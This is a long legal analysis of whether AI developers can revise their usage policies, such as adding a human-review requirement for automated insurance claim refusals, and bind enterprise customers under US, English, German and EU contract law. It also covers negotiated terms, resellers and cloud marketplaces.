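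This reasoning would seriously harm developers if other courts adopted it in full. The judge treated the power to change the document as a reason to exclude all of it, not just later versions. Under the same reasoning, an AI contract would exclude even the usage policy that was online on the day of signing.

The decision can be read more narrowly, with good reason. It comes from a trial court, so other judges need not follow it. The clause she quoted referred to the terms on the website without mentioning later versions, whereas the insurer agreed to the policy "as updated" and so should have expected updates. The missing evidence about the website in 2009 might also have been enough to decide the point.

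The ruling on the website also did not change the outcome. Drug Mart had signed separate forms with the same New York clause when it shipped goods, and the judge enforced the clause from those forms and dismissed the case. The law blog LexBlog describes the decision as a challenge to one-sided amendments in "at least some circumstances", and the decision supports little more than that. The insurer would certainly cite it, but probably would not win on it alone.

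### From arbitration clauses to limits on use

In most of these cases a company was trying to keep a customer or employee out of court, but the courts applied general rules. Both *Tile* and *Rickes* rest on ordinary state contract law, which also governs a ban on automated claims decisions. In *Douglas* the unannounced changes included higher charges as well as arbitration, and in *Photobucket* they included the use of people's photographs. Olshan's *Colorado Federal Court Allows Privacy and AI Training Claims to Proceed* reads the *Photobucket* ruling as a warning to companies that hope to get consent for new uses of data by updating their terms.

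Some authority also supports enforcing new terms unrelated to arbitration. In *Rodriguez v. Instagram*, a California court dismissed a user's challenge to a revised user agreement that Instagram had announced in advance. *Court Blesses Instagram's Right to Unilaterally Amend Its User Agreement*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the two versions differed little in substance. The case is therefore weak support for enforcing a revision that forbids something a customer does every day.

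Morrison Foerster's *Email Isn't Enough* finds that the law on notice has changed less than how closely judges scrutinize notice, often in disputes over newly added arbitration clauses. The notice requirement should apply to usage policies too, though perhaps less strictly, because unlike arbitration clauses they don't take away the right to sue.

Acceptance is harder to infer from continued use when that use breaks the new rule. An arbitration clause requires nothing of a customer until there is a dispute, so Broad and Doe could open Tile's app without doing anything inconsistent with it. The insurer, however, would be using the model in the way the new rule forbids. If its contract had no modification clause, a judge could easily see this as a refusal of the developer's offer, particularly if the insurer had also objected in writing. The Ninth Circuit disregarded what Tile's users privately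 thought, but a letter from the insurer's general counsel would tell the developer about the objection. A modification clause would help the developer because the insurer's consent would date from signing, and its later defiance would look like a breach.

Consumers can also usually reject new terms by deleting an app, whereas the insurer is committed for two years. A right to leave would strengthen the developer's argument, and OpenAI offered a limited one in its 2025 services agreement. If an update materially reduced what the services could do, OpenAI had to email the customer, who then had five business days to give thirty days' notice of termination. But a stricter usage policy leaves the model as capable as before, so a customer probably could not have used that clause to escape a new prohibition.

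### One revision under four wordings

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, announced that the new policy would take effect on 12 November. That gave deployers 35 days' notice, five more than the company's standard commercial terms require. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counts the new policy as the fifth version since September 2023. Two of the earlier versions took effect 20 days apart, on 6 and 26 June 2024.

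Anthropic describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a guide for German product teams, reports that, according to Anthropic, the duties for high-risk uses such as insurance remain the same and the new text only defines more exactly when they apply. A developer that merely clarifies a rule can argue that the old version already prohibited the practice, in which case it does not need a modification clause. Cornelißen adds that customers or a company's own lawyers can more easily cite a rule against a product team now that the text spells it out.

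The insurer's case is different because its developer's policy allowed unreviewed refusals when the insurer signed its contract. Suppose this developer follows Anthropic's calendar, announcing the review requirement on 8 October 2026 and putting it into effect on 12 November. Whether the insurer has to comply depends largely on a few words in its contract.

If the contract refers to "the Usage Policy in effect on the date of signature," the insurer can keep refusing small claims automatically until the contract ends on 31 December 2027. A contract that names the policy without giving a date or mentioning updates probably has the same effect, since one party can't change a contract alone. The developer would have to get the insurer to agree to the revised policy, perhaps by offering a lower price, or wait for the renewal.

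*Tile* creates a risk for the insurer under this wording, because the court found acceptance without asking how the earlier terms could be amended. The developer might email that any use of the model after 12 November means agreement, and later cite the case. The insurer should reply in writing before that date that it does not agree, because the developer could not then reasonably take the insurer's use of the model as consent. A clause requiring both parties to sign any amendment would protect the insurer further.

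The version that applies can also affect when the developer may suspend a customer. The 2025 text of Anthropic's policy provided for suspension if the company learned of a violation, but Rijo points out that the 2026 text requires only a suspicion. A customer whose contract fixed the 2025 version could insist on the older standard, unless the main agreement gave Anthropic a wider right to suspend.

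The insurer agreed to **"the Usage Policy as updated from time to time."** It therefore consented to updates in advance, but the wording doesn't specify how it would learn of them. If the developer only posted the new version on its website on 8 October, a court following *Shutterfly* could hold the insurer to it from 12 November. Under *Douglas* and *Stover*, the new version would probably not bind the insurer until someone there responsible for the contract knew about it. If the lawyers first read it on 1 December, the old policy would then still apply to the refusals of the previous nineteen days.

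From then on, the insurer has little argument about notice, and a letter of protest won't help much, because the insurer has already agreed to accept such changes. It would have to argue that the change went further than the clause allows. But even a broadly worded clause covers only the document it names. For example, OpenAI's service terms include a clause that ranks them above the customer's agreement. That clause has force only if the signed agreement adopts the service terms, so a customer whose contract adopts only "the Usage Policy as updated" could resist it.

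If the contract binds the insurer to **"the Usage Policy as updated, on 30 days' written notice to the Customer,"** the developer must give proper notice before a new policy applies. If it does so on 8 October, the 30 days end on 7 November and the new policy binds the insurer from 12 November as planned. If the contract required 60 days, the insurer could carry on as before until 7 December. Large contracts often specify an address for notices, such as the general counsel's office. An email sent only to the engineer who opened the account might not start the notice period. In that case, if the developer wrote to the right address on 20 October, the new rule could not apply before 19 November.

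In return, the developer has to prove only that it sent the notice in the agreed way, and the insurer can't object that its own general counsel never read it. Anthropic's standard clause protects customers less than this wording does, because posting the update is enough to start the 30 days. In law, time to respond also mainly means time to read the terms and decide what to do. Thirty-five days is enough for that, although it may be far too short to bring adjusters back from other work.

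If the contract says **"the Usage Policy as updated, unless the Customer objects within 30 days of notice,"** the insurer would accept an update by staying silent. Silence does not normally count as acceptance, which is why the 45-day opt-out did not help Thermo Fisher, but companies can agree in a signed contract that it will. If the insurer received notice on 8 October and did nothing by 7 November, the review requirement would bind it from 12 November. A two-sentence email objecting before the deadline would keep the old policy in force.

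The contract should also specify what happens after a customer objects. It may keep the old policy in force for the rest of the term, or let the developer end the contract and refund any prepaid fees. If the contract doesn't address this, the insurer keeps both the service and the old rules for more than thirteen months. Among customers with this clause, those with a legal department will track the deadline and object to whatever costs them money, while smaller ones will mostly miss it. The new rule would therefore bind the customers that the developer could already control by closing their accounts.

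## How far a one-sided change may go

Suppose the insurer's contract adopts the usage policy "as updated, on 30 days' written notice", and the developer gave proper notice. The insurer can then object only to what the new version requires. Its lawyers will argue that a power to rewrite terms has limits even if the contract states none. American courts agree, and have set those limits mostly in disputes involving banks, employers and a video-rental chain.

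### Promises that one side can take back

A promise is illusory if it leaves the promisor free not to perform. A supplier that promises to deliver "if we feel like it" has promised nothing, so its customer has received no consideration and owes nothing in return. A clause that lets a developer change any term at any time raises this problem, because the developer could use it to cancel its own duty to supply the model.

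When customers of the video-rental chain Blockbuster rented films on its website, a Facebook program called Beacon passed the titles on to their Facebook friends. Cathryn Harris and other customers sued under a federal privacy statute, and Blockbuster tried to send the case to arbitration under its online terms. Those terms also allowed it to modify them "at any time, and at its sole discretion", with or without notice, and changes took effect as soon as it posted them. In *Harris v. Blockbuster Inc* (2009), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas held the arbitration clause illusory because Blockbuster could have changed the rules even for disputes that had already arisen, even though it had not tried to.

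The court contrasted Blockbuster's clause with an arbitration programme at the engineering company Halliburton, which the Texas Supreme Court had upheld. Halliburton could not apply an amendment to a dispute it already knew about, and it had to give ten days' notice before ending the programme. *Stop Saying "We Can Amend This Agreement Whenever We Want"!* (2009), on Eric Goldman's blog, described Blockbuster's clause as "industry-standard and entirely typical", so many companies had reason to copy Halliburton. AI developers have mostly done so. Anthropic gives 30 days' notice and rules out retroactive changes. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement exempted disputes that arose before an update, and promised at least 30 days' notice of any update that OpenAI judged would materially affect the customer.

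Companies that skip these precautions can still lose in court. Ticketmaster's terms let the company change them without notice and apply the changes to tickets people had already bought. *Ticketmaster’s Attempt to Game Arbitration Services Fails*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the Ninth Circuit counted this against Ticketmaster in finding its arbitration rules unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce.

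*Harris* would help the insurer less than it seems to. In an arbitration clause, both sides give up the right to go to court, so a company that can escape the clause has given nothing for the customer's promise. A usage policy restricts only the customer, and the developer provides the model in return. The Fifth Circuit, applying Texas law in an unpublished opinion, accepted that the rest of a contract can supply the consideration for an arbitration clause, though the clause may still be illusory if one party can escape it on its own. The insurer would therefore have to show that the developer could escape its duty to supply the service. If the insurer succeeded, it might have no contract left, when it wants the service for the remaining thirteen months.

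California courts would rather limit a one-sided power to change a contract than throw out the contract. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell promised to retrain and reassign managers whose jobs disappeared, so long as no change materially affected its business plan. In October 1991 it announced that the policy would end the following April, and it later chose not to argue in court that any such change had occurred. Justice Chin, for a 4–3 majority in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), wrote that an unqualified right to modify or terminate a contract is unenforceable, but that a right subject to limits such as fairness and reasonable notice is valid. The majority considered Pacific Bell's promise real because the company had to keep it while the policy was in force. The company could end the policy after a reasonable time, on reasonable notice, and without taking away benefits that employees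 had already earned. Chief Justice George objected in dissent that this bound the employer only for as long as it wished to keep the promise.

The developer can cite *Asmus* to show that its modification clause is valid, but the case doesn't justify every change made under such a clause. Pacific Bell had made a promise that the majority read as having no definite end date, and its managers had promised nothing in return. The insurer and the developer exchanged promises for a fixed two years. Chin noted that the rule requiring new consideration applies to contracts of that kind. The Ninth Circuit drew the same distinction under Arizona law in *Bennett v. Isagenix* (2024), a dispute over new terms that let a company refuse renewal at its sole discretion. Because the developer has offered the insurer nothing new, it has to show that the consent the insurer gave at signing covers the change.

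### Good faith, and contracts that leave little room for it

Every contract in California includes an unwritten duty of good faith and fair dealing, which matters most where one side has a discretionary power over the other. The leading case is *Carma v. Marathon* (1992). Carma rented commercial premises from Marathon and needed its consent to transfer them to a new occupant. The lease allowed Marathon to respond to such a request by ending the lease, renting to the newcomer directly and keeping any profit. The premises had gained in value, and when Carma asked for consent, Marathon used this right. The court of appeal called this bad faith, but the California Supreme Court reversed that decision and ruled for Marathon.

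The court accepted that a party can breach the duty by objectively unreasonable conduct, whatever its motive. It also discussed law professor Steven Burton's theory that a party may use its discretion to take opportunities the contract preserved for it, but not to recapture ones it gave up when it made the contract. But the duty can't override an express term. Carma's lease described exactly what Marathon did, so Carma should have expected it.

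Some companies word their contracts to avoid the duty of good faith. The Daily Journal's *Drafting around good faith* gives the example of record companies, which often bargain for unlimited discretion. In *Third Story Music v. Waits* (1995), a California appeals court allowed Warner to refuse a licence for old Tom Waits recordings because its contract expressly let it leave them unsold and it had guaranteed a minimum payment. The court would have implied a duty of good faith only if the contract would otherwise have been illusory. A developer could try the same with a clause letting it forbid any use, including the customer's existing ones, for any reason. A court might well enforce the clause if the developer also owed the customer something it could not withdraw.

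Anthropic's standard terms let it end the contract without a reason on 30 days' notice, and let the customer leave at any time. A customer on those terms can hardly complain that a new prohibition ruined the bargain, because Anthropic could have ended the service altogether just as quickly. The limits on changing terms therefore matter mainly to customers with a fixed term and a spending commitment, and most of those customers are large.

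### New rules on old subjects

Bank of America's credit card agreements let it "change any term, condition, service or feature" of an account at any time. In June 1992 the bank began adding a term that let either side have any dispute decided by an arbitrator or a referee instead of a judge and jury. It notified customers through half-page notices enclosed with their monthly statements. The bank won at a 17-day trial, but on appeal Justice Phelan held in *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998) that the customers had not agreed to the new term.

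The original agreements ran to about seven pages and covered interest, fees, lost cards, credit reports and even the monitoring of phone calls, but they did not say how the parties would resolve legal disputes. Phelan reasoned that a customer who agrees to future changes agrees only to changes within the "universe of terms" of the original contract. A bank that adds a term on an entirely new subject, which neither side had in mind at the start, is trying to regain an opportunity it gave up. Reading the clause without that limit would also invite the claim that the whole agreement was illusory.

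Phelan compared several older bank cases, which resemble a dispute over a usage policy more than the arbitration notice does. In *Perdue v. Crocker National Bank* (1985), customers had agreed to the bank's "present and future" charges, so it could raise its fee for bounced checks, though only in good faith. A New York savings bank that already required depositors to present a passbook could later demand a bond from those who had lost theirs. But a San Francisco savings bank could not amend its bylaws to stop paying interest on accounts that had been dormant for ten years. Its depositors had agreed that it could amend the bylaws without notice or consent, and their contract already covered interest, but the court refused to enforce the amendment because it materially changed that contract.

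*Badie* and *Carma* can be reconciled by how specific each contract was. Marathon's lease spelled out the step it took, while the bank relied on a general power to change terms. A usage policy clause is usually closer to the bank's. The insurer deserves less sympathy than the bank's customers, though, because it had lawyers and is not losing a jury trial. It may also be unable to use the rule that courts read unclear standard terms against their drafter, because Anthropic's terms provide that neither side counts as the drafter.

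Much depends on how broadly a court describes the policy's original subject. The developer will say that the policy was always about acceptable uses of the model, and that requiring human review of insurance claims is one more condition on use. The insurer will say that it agreed to a list of forbidden purposes, and that the developer is now telling it how to staff its claims department. If the policy at signing already required human review in lending or medicine, adding insurance looks like a change to an existing term, such as a higher fee for bounced checks. If the policy contained only outright prohibitions, a duty to employ reviewers is much closer to a new kind of term.

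### Which policy changes would survive

A ban that responds to a newly found danger has the best chance of being upheld. A policy meant to prevent harmful uses has to cover harms nobody knew about at signing, and customers can see this from how developers describe their policies. Anthropic, for example, called its policy a "living document" when it added rules in 2025 on agentic AI, software that carries out tasks by itself, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*. Suppose the developer discovered in September 2026 that its model wrongly recommends refusing insurance claims far more often when they are written in poor English. To justify a ban, its most useful evidence would be a dated internal report on those errors.

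Other developers' rules would also help show whether a change is reasonable. In the Ninth Circuit's *Windy Cove, Inc. v. Circle K Stores Inc* (2024), a fuel buyer complained that its supplier had set petrol prices in bad faith under an exclusive contract. The supplier won because its prices were within the range its competitors charged, and the buyer had no evidence that the prices were discriminatory or commercially unreasonable. The court was applying a statute about the price of goods, so the case is only an analogy. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI both require human review of certain insurance decisions, so it would be hard to call a similar rule from the insurer's developer unreasonable.

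The developer's best general argument is that a model's known dangers can change a lot in six months. If the developer had to honour each old policy for two years, it would sometimes have to keep supplying a use it knew to be harmful. The insurer understood this when it agreed to updates, and may have paid less because of it.

The insurer will reply that it paid for a defined service and planned its staffing around what the policy then allowed, and that a developer that wanted to be free to change the policy could have sold monthly access. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement supports the insurer. Most updates did not apply to order forms already signed, but OpenAI could still suspend the service to stop a use that posed a credible risk of harm. A developer can apparently keep its rules stable for the length of an order and still act in an emergency, so the need for speed justifies urgent changes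 better than routine ones.

A clarification is harmless if it only explains what the policy already required. But calling a rule a clarification implies that it applied all along. If that were correct, every refusal the insurer had issued without review since January 2026 would be a breach, despite any promise not to change terms retroactively. A court would compare the two versions of the policy rather than accept the developer's description. Emails in which the developer's staff had approved the insurer's process would be strong evidence that the rule was new.

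Suppose that the developer starts selling its own claims-handling software in January 2027, then forbids customers to automate refusals except through approved products, and so far has approved only its own. The developer may cite safety, but the danger is the same whichever program sends the refusal. The developer would be recapturing an opportunity, in Burton's sense, because it sold the insurer the means to automate claims and now wants to sell it again. Under *Carma*, wanting more money is not bad faith in itself, so the insurer would need to prove that the exception had no honest safety basis. The insurer should also check its existing contract. Anthropic's standard terms, for example, forbid customers to use its services to build a competing product. An insurer that licenses its claims system to other insurers could fall under that rule once Anthropic sold something similar, even though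 the text had not changed.

A complete ban on using the model for claims would be the hardest change to defend, because the insurer bought access for that purpose. It would still owe about $13 million for access it could use only for other things. If the order form describes the purchase as "automated claims assessment", the developer would be in the same position as the San Francisco bank that stopped paying interest, but if the form mentions only access to the model, the developer can answer that it still supplies what it sold. In both cases, a developer that thought the use too dangerous to continue would look far more reasonable if it released the insurer from the remaining payments.

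The review requirement in the insurer's case is less drastic. Suppose the software denies 10,000 small claims a month and a proper review takes fifteen minutes. The reviews would take 2,500 hours a month. At $60 an hour, they would cost $150,000, equal to 15 percent of what the insurer already pays the developer. The insurer would still get most of the benefit it expected. If a California court found the clause broad enough to cover the subject, it would probably enforce the requirement.

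### England, Germany and the EU

A British or German insurer that accepted either developer's standard terms would have a contract governed by Irish law. Ireland has no general statute on unfair terms between businesses, and its courts recognise no general duty of good faith in contracts. The insurer would have to negotiate for the law of its own country to apply, and that law might protect it less than it hoped.

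In England, section 3 of the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 protects a business that deals on another's written standard terms. The supplier cannot rely on a term to provide a performance "substantially different from that which was reasonably expected" unless it proves that the term was reasonable when the parties made the contract. A powerful deployer will find this protection hard to use. If it negotiated substantial changes, it was probably not dealing on standard terms, as the Court of Appeal held in a 2017 case about a bank loan. In *Paragon Finance v Nash* (2001), the same court decided that a lender did not alter its own performance by raising its interest rates. A developer could say the same of a rule that restricts the customer but does not change the model, although that argument would be weaker if the rule banned the customer's main use.

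Section 27 is a bigger obstacle. It removes these protections where English law applies only because the parties chose it. If the parties choose no law, a contract for services normally falls under the law of the provider's country, which is Ireland for Anthropic's British customers. A British insurer that persuades Anthropic to accept English law would therefore usually still lack the Act's protections.

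English common law would limit a developer's power to change its policy, through cases including *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015). A chief engineer had disappeared from a BP tanker, and his contract denied death benefits if, in the company's opinion, his own wilful act had caused his death. BP decided that he had killed himself and refused to pay his widow. The UK Supreme Court ruled for her by three votes to two. A party with a contractual discretion must consider the relevant matters, ignore irrelevant ones and avoid a result that no reasonable decision-maker could reach, and BP's evidence was too weak to support a finding as unlikely as suicide. Employers owe their staff more than businesses owe each other, so a developer would face a lighter form of this test. It would normally pass if it had studied the risk and recorded its reasons, but it might fail if it had copied a rival's new rule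 without considering the effect on customers.

German courts are stricter. Under section 307 of the Civil Code, a standard term is void, even between businesses, if it unreasonably disadvantages the other side contrary to good faith. Unclear wording can be enough to make a term void. Section 308 lets a supplier reserve the right to change what it promised only if the change is reasonable for the customer. Section 308 is aimed at consumer contracts, but courts also use it as a guide for business ones. A clause adopting a policy "as updated from time to time", without stating reasons for updates or limits on them, would probably fail.

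The consequence would also be more severe than in California. Phelan rejected one change and left Bank of America free to make others. A German court normally refuses to narrow an excessive clause to an acceptable scope, so it would strike out the whole clause, and the developer could not impose even a modest safety rule that a narrower clause would have allowed. A developer contracting under German law should therefore list the reasons for which it may change the policy and let the customer end the contract if it does.

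This control does not cover individually negotiated terms, but a clause counts as negotiated only if the developer was seriously willing to change its substance, and merely discussing it is not enough. Many large German customers would therefore still have the protection. Germany's governing parties promised in their 2025 coalition agreement to relax these rules for contracts between large companies.

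EU law itself adds little. The directive on unfair contract terms covers only consumers. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, controls unfair terms that one business imposes on another, but only those about access to data, its use, and related liability. It could cover a clause on what the developer may do with the insurer's claims files, but not a rule requiring someone to read them. A 2019 regulation gives businesses that sell through online platforms at least 15 days' notice of new terms and a right to end the contract. It covers marketplaces and app stores, but not the purchase of a model for a company's own work, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing it.

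An article in the European Parliament's 2023 draft of the AI Act would have made unfair terms unenforceable when a supplier imposed them on a small company or start-up for tools used in high-risk AI systems. The final Act left it out, and the article would not have covered a large insurer anyway.

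## Terms that large customers negotiate and resellers pass on

Statutes and case law give a large company only modest protection against a changing usage policy, but it can negotiate more before signing. Courts usually enforce the protections in the contract and rarely add ones the company didn't ask for.

### Companies that can look after themselves

Courts call a company sophisticated if it has the experience and legal advice to understand a contract and bargain over it. New York's highest court decided a typical dispute between two such companies in *Vermont Teddy Bear v. 538 Madison Realty* (2004). A neighbouring building had partly collapsed and damaged the toy company's rented shop. The lease let the company leave if the landlord did not restore the premises within a year, and the company argued that the landlord also had to tell it when the repairs were done. The court refused to add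 that duty because the two companies had negotiated the lease at arm's length and could have included it themselves.

California courts take a similar view. In 1984 a rocket motor failed and left Western Union's satellite Westar VI in a useless orbit. The insurers that covered the loss sued McDonnell Douglas, which had supplied the rocket stage. In *Appalachian Insurance v. McDonnell Douglas* (1989), a California appeals court enforced a contract term that put this risk on Western Union, a large company that could negotiate and buy insurance. An insurer that deploys an AI model and accepted a usage policy "as updated from time to time" should likewise expect a judge to enforce that term, without adding limits on updates beyond those that good faith already imposes.

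Unconscionability seldom helps such a company. California courts look for both an unfair bargaining process and an unfair result, and a customer with lawyers and a choice of suppliers has trouble showing that the process was unfair. Courts elsewhere are no more generous. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a bug in Timberline's program caused a building contractor to bid $1.95 million too low for a project. The program's licence limited Timberline's liability to the price of the software. Washington's Supreme Court enforced that limit, although Mortenson had never signed the licence and Timberline already knew about the bug.

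Businesses do occasionally win. In *A&M Produce v. FMC* (1982), a California farming company bought a machine for sizing tomatoes, a crop it had never grown. FMC disclaimed all warranties on the back of its printed form, and its staff did not point this out. A California appeals court found the disclaimer unconscionable. The insurer has a legal department and could have gone to another developer, so it looks much more like Mortenson than A&M.

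The same attitude helps a deployer that did negotiate. Under section 1651 of California's Civil Code, terms written specially for a deal prevail over terms copied from a form if the two can't be reconciled. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, applied the same principle to a shipping contract in *The Starsin* (2003). The owners of damaged timber needed to know which company had agreed to carry it. On the front of the shipping document, an agent had signed for the charterer as carrier, while the small print on the back named the shipowner. The Lords followed the wording on the front because business people give more weight to words chosen for the transaction than to a printed form.

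The negotiated term overrides the usage policy only if the two actually conflict. If the insurer's order form describes the purchase as "automated claims assessment", the developer can argue that requiring a human check before each refusal is compatible with that description, since the software still does the assessing. The argument fails if the order form states that the insurer "may refuse claims under $2,000 without human review".

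### What a large customer can ask for

Companies seldom publish their negotiated AI contracts. Federal agencies' terms are easier to find, because Carahsoft, a reseller of software to the US government, posts them online. Anthropic and OpenAI have each adapted their standard terms for these agencies, and most of the changes would also suit a private customer such as an insurer.

An agency might not get the same terms today. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, removed Anthropic from its schedule of pre-negotiated contracts in early 2026, according to Goodwin (2026). In September, GSA announced an OpenAI deal that includes the agency's own AI terms. The posted agreements are still evidence of what developers have been willing to accept.

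The simplest protection is to fix the version of the usage policy. Under Anthropic's agency terms, the company may email an update to its usage policy, but the update does not apply during the current order "unless Customer purchases additional Services". With this clause, the insurer would keep its original usage policy only until it bought more services. If a storm in December 2026 doubled its claims and it bought extra capacity, the November policy would start to apply.

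OpenAI's agency agreement, which GSA approved on 30 April 2026, carries a similar risk. It applies the policies in force on the date of the agreement, the latest order form or the latest renewal, whichever is most recent. A web page where the customer buys services counts as an order form, and the customer's authorised staff may be able to buy extra licences there. An IT administrator who adds twenty licences could therefore bring in a stricter policy without any lawyer noticing. The insurer's contract should state that later purchases come under the original policy.

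These agreements also distinguish material updates from minor ones, usually without defining the difference. Anthropic promises to negotiate if an agency considers a policy update material, yet a few lines later the agency agrees that such updates are not material. An insurer facing $150,000 a month in review costs would call the new rule material, while the developer might call it a clarification. An agreement could settle the question in advance by defining an update as material if it forbids a listed use or adds more than a stated sum to the cost of that use.

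Developers can also use dated documents to protect themselves. OpenAI's published extract from its Pentagon contract cites a military directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023. OpenAI maintains that the Pentagon must keep to the standards of that time even if it later relaxes them. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman finds only limited support for this claim, because OpenAI has not published the wording that would show whether later amendments to the directive apply to the contract.

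An order-of-precedence clause determines which document prevails when two conflict. OpenAI's April 2026 agreement keeps the ranking from its 2025 standard terms, which puts the policies last, while an earlier, undated agency agreement from OpenAI puts them first. Under the agency agreement's ranking, the November rule would override a sentence in the order form allowing unreviewed refusals.

The earlier agreement made up for this by fixing the policies as they stood on its effective date and requiring the customer's consent to material updates. A customer that accepted the same ranking without a fixed version of the policies would be worse off than with no ranking, because the ordinary rule would at least favour its order form.

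Some contracts bar the supplier from reducing the service. OpenAI's addendum for government customers requires an authorised official's express consent before any "material reduction in Services" takes effect. Like the exit right in OpenAI's 2025 agreement, this term protects the product, so it would not cover a review requirement that leaves the product unchanged. The insurer instead needs a clause that lists claims handling as a use and bars updates that prohibit it or make it materially more expensive. A developer would probably insist on an exception for newly discovered dangers.

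A right to leave with a refund is easier for a developer to grant, because the developer doesn't have to keep supplying a use it considers unsafe. Under the April 2026 agreement, OpenAI refunds unused fees if it discontinues a service, but this again covers changes to the product, not to the policy. Its data-processing terms are a better model. Customers have 30 days to object to a new subcontractor that would handle personal data. The two sides then look for an alternative, and if they find none within another 30 days, either can end the affected services and OpenAI refunds prepaid fees for the unused period.

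If the insurer had the same right for policy updates, it could receive notice on 8 October 2026, object on 7 November and leave on 7 December, and the developer would lose nearly $13 million in remaining payments. A developer would have to consider such losses across its customers before it tightened a rule. But the insurer still could not continue its practice with this model, so it would have to find another developer that allows unreviewed refusals or bring its adjusters back. The right is therefore most useful to a deployer that can switch quickly.

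A notice-and-cure clause gives a customer time to correct a breach before the supplier acts on it. The earlier OpenAI agreement allowed either side to terminate for a material breach only if the other had not cured it within 30 days of written notice. If the insurer had this clause and received written notice on 1 December, it would have until 31 December to start reviewing refusals.

The clause gives an insurer little protection if it covers termination but not suspension, because an insurer without access to the model can't process claims while it corrects the breach. OpenAI's April 2026 agreement allows suspension only when the law requires it or there is a "Security Emergency", but it defines an emergency to include any use that could reasonably lead to a credible risk of harm. A developer could argue that refusing valid claims without review meets that definition.

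The broadest protection is a refusal of all online terms. Under a typical clause, nothing on a website or click-through screen would bind the customer, even if an employee accepted it. Developers' contracts contain the reverse. Both OpenAI agreements, for example, void any terms in the customer's purchase orders.

Some case law supports enforcing such a refusal. In *Morgan Laboratories v. Micro Data Base Systems* (1997), the parties had signed a software contract that could be changed only in a signed writing. A federal court in California held that a licence packaged with a later copy of the software had not changed where they could sue. An insurer with this protection would not have to worry about its engineers accepting online terms with a click. But if the contract also attached no usage policy, the insurer would have none to obey, and few developers that treat the policy as a safeguard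 would agree to that. The insurer could more realistically ask to attach one version of the policy and refuse all others.

Even large customers cannot always negotiate these terms. Tillipman notes that many agencies get AI, such as Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini, as an upgrade to software they already license. To change the AI terms, they would have to reopen the whole agreement, so the supplier's standard terms usually stay. A company that adds an AI feature to its office software has the same problem.

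### When another company stands in between

Under a rule lawyers call privity, a contract normally binds only the companies that made it, and only they can enforce it. Suppose the insurer stops buying from the developer and instead buys claims software from a vendor that built it on the developer's model. The vendor has accepted the usage policy, but the insurer has a contract only with the vendor. If the insurer sends out claim refusals that no one has read, the developer cannot sue it for breach of contract.

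A flow-down clause is meant to deal with this by requiring the vendor to put the developer's rules into its customer contracts. The insurer then owes the vendor the same conduct that the vendor owes the developer, so the developer can demand compliance from the vendor, and the vendor can demand it from the insurer.

A policy update can put the vendor's two contracts in conflict. The November rule might bind the vendor after 30 days under the developer's modification clause, while the vendor's two-year contract with the insurer contains only the old policy. The vendor would then breach its contract with the developer by letting the insurer carry on, or its contract with the insurer by cutting it off. Anthropic's standard terms make the vendor responsible for activity under its account, so it can't simply blame its customer. A careful vendor passes on the policy "as updated" and reserves the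 right to suspend customers that ignore it. A powerful insurer may refuse both terms, and the vendor then has to decide whether the sale is worth the risk.

Privity has an exception for third-party beneficiaries, outsiders whom a contract was meant to benefit. The California Supreme Court set out the test in *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019). The contract must in fact benefit the outsider, and providing that benefit must have been a motivating purpose of the parties. Letting the outsider sue must also fit the contract's aims and the parties' reasonable expectations. The plaintiff, an employee who alleged that she had been underpaid, failed this test when she tried to sue her employer's payroll company, because the employer had hired the company for the employer's own benefit.

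A developer has a better claim than she did. The vendor puts the usage policy into its customer contracts largely because the developer demands it, so protecting the developer is plausibly one purpose of the clause. But companies often exclude third-party beneficiaries altogether, as OpenAI does in both agency agreements. A developer that wants to sue its vendors' customers should require the vendors to name it as a beneficiary in those contracts.

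People the policy protects might also want to enforce it. If a program refused someone's insurance claim, that person could cite Anthropic's statement that its requirements for high-risk uses "are meant to protect individuals". The statement helps show that one purpose of the requirements is to benefit claimants, and not every version of Anthropic's terms excludes third-party beneficiaries. A court would probably still reject the suit, because Anthropic keeps the choice of whether to warn, limit or cut off a customer that breaks the rules, and lawsuits by thousands of policyholders would take that choice away.

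English law is clearer because the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract says so, or if the term is meant to benefit the outsider, unless the parties intended otherwise in that second case. German law also recognises contracts that give an outsider a right to sue. Ireland, whose law governs both developers' standard terms for European customers, has no comparable general statute.

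### Buying a model through a cloud

AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* states that Anthropic itself sells the Claude models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for using many developers' models. Anyone who uses Claude there agrees to a version of Anthropic's commercial terms dated 18 August 2025. Those terms incorporate the usage policy and have the same modification clause as Anthropic's standard contract.

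Anthropic therefore doesn't need a flow-down clause or third-party rights to enforce its policy against a Bedrock customer. A large insurer may have spent months negotiating cure periods and limits on changes into its main agreement with Amazon. Those protections don't bind Anthropic, which isn't a party to that agreement and whose own terms include a clause making them the entire agreement about the use of its services. The insurer has to negotiate with Anthropic as well if it wants to be held to a fixed version of the usage policy.

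The Canadian developer Cohere also sells its models directly on Bedrock, though customers pay Amazon. If one of a customer's users breaks Cohere's rules, the customer must notify Cohere immediately and follow its instructions, which may include blocking that user. Amazon itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models, and its extra terms for them are links to the models' open-source licences. Those licences don't list forbidden uses, so restrictions on Qwen customers come mainly from Amazon's own terms.

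Even a developer with a direct contract may need the cloud provider's help to enforce it. Anthropic (2024) reserved the right, in its September 2024 Bedrock terms, to require Amazon to suspend a customer. Amazon also gave Anthropic usage data, including alerts when someone submitted harmful content, but not the customer's prompts or the model's answers. The 2025 terms let Anthropic suspend customers but do not mention Amazon's role. Since Amazon runs Bedrock, Anthropic presumably still depends on Amazon to block an account, under an agreement the two companies have not published.

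Buying through a cloud provider can also add a second set of rules. An archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* covers Bedrock and Vertex AI, Google's equivalent, and requires customers to also comply with the cloud provider's policies. An insurer that persuaded Anthropic to keep its usage policy unchanged could still face a new restriction from Google.

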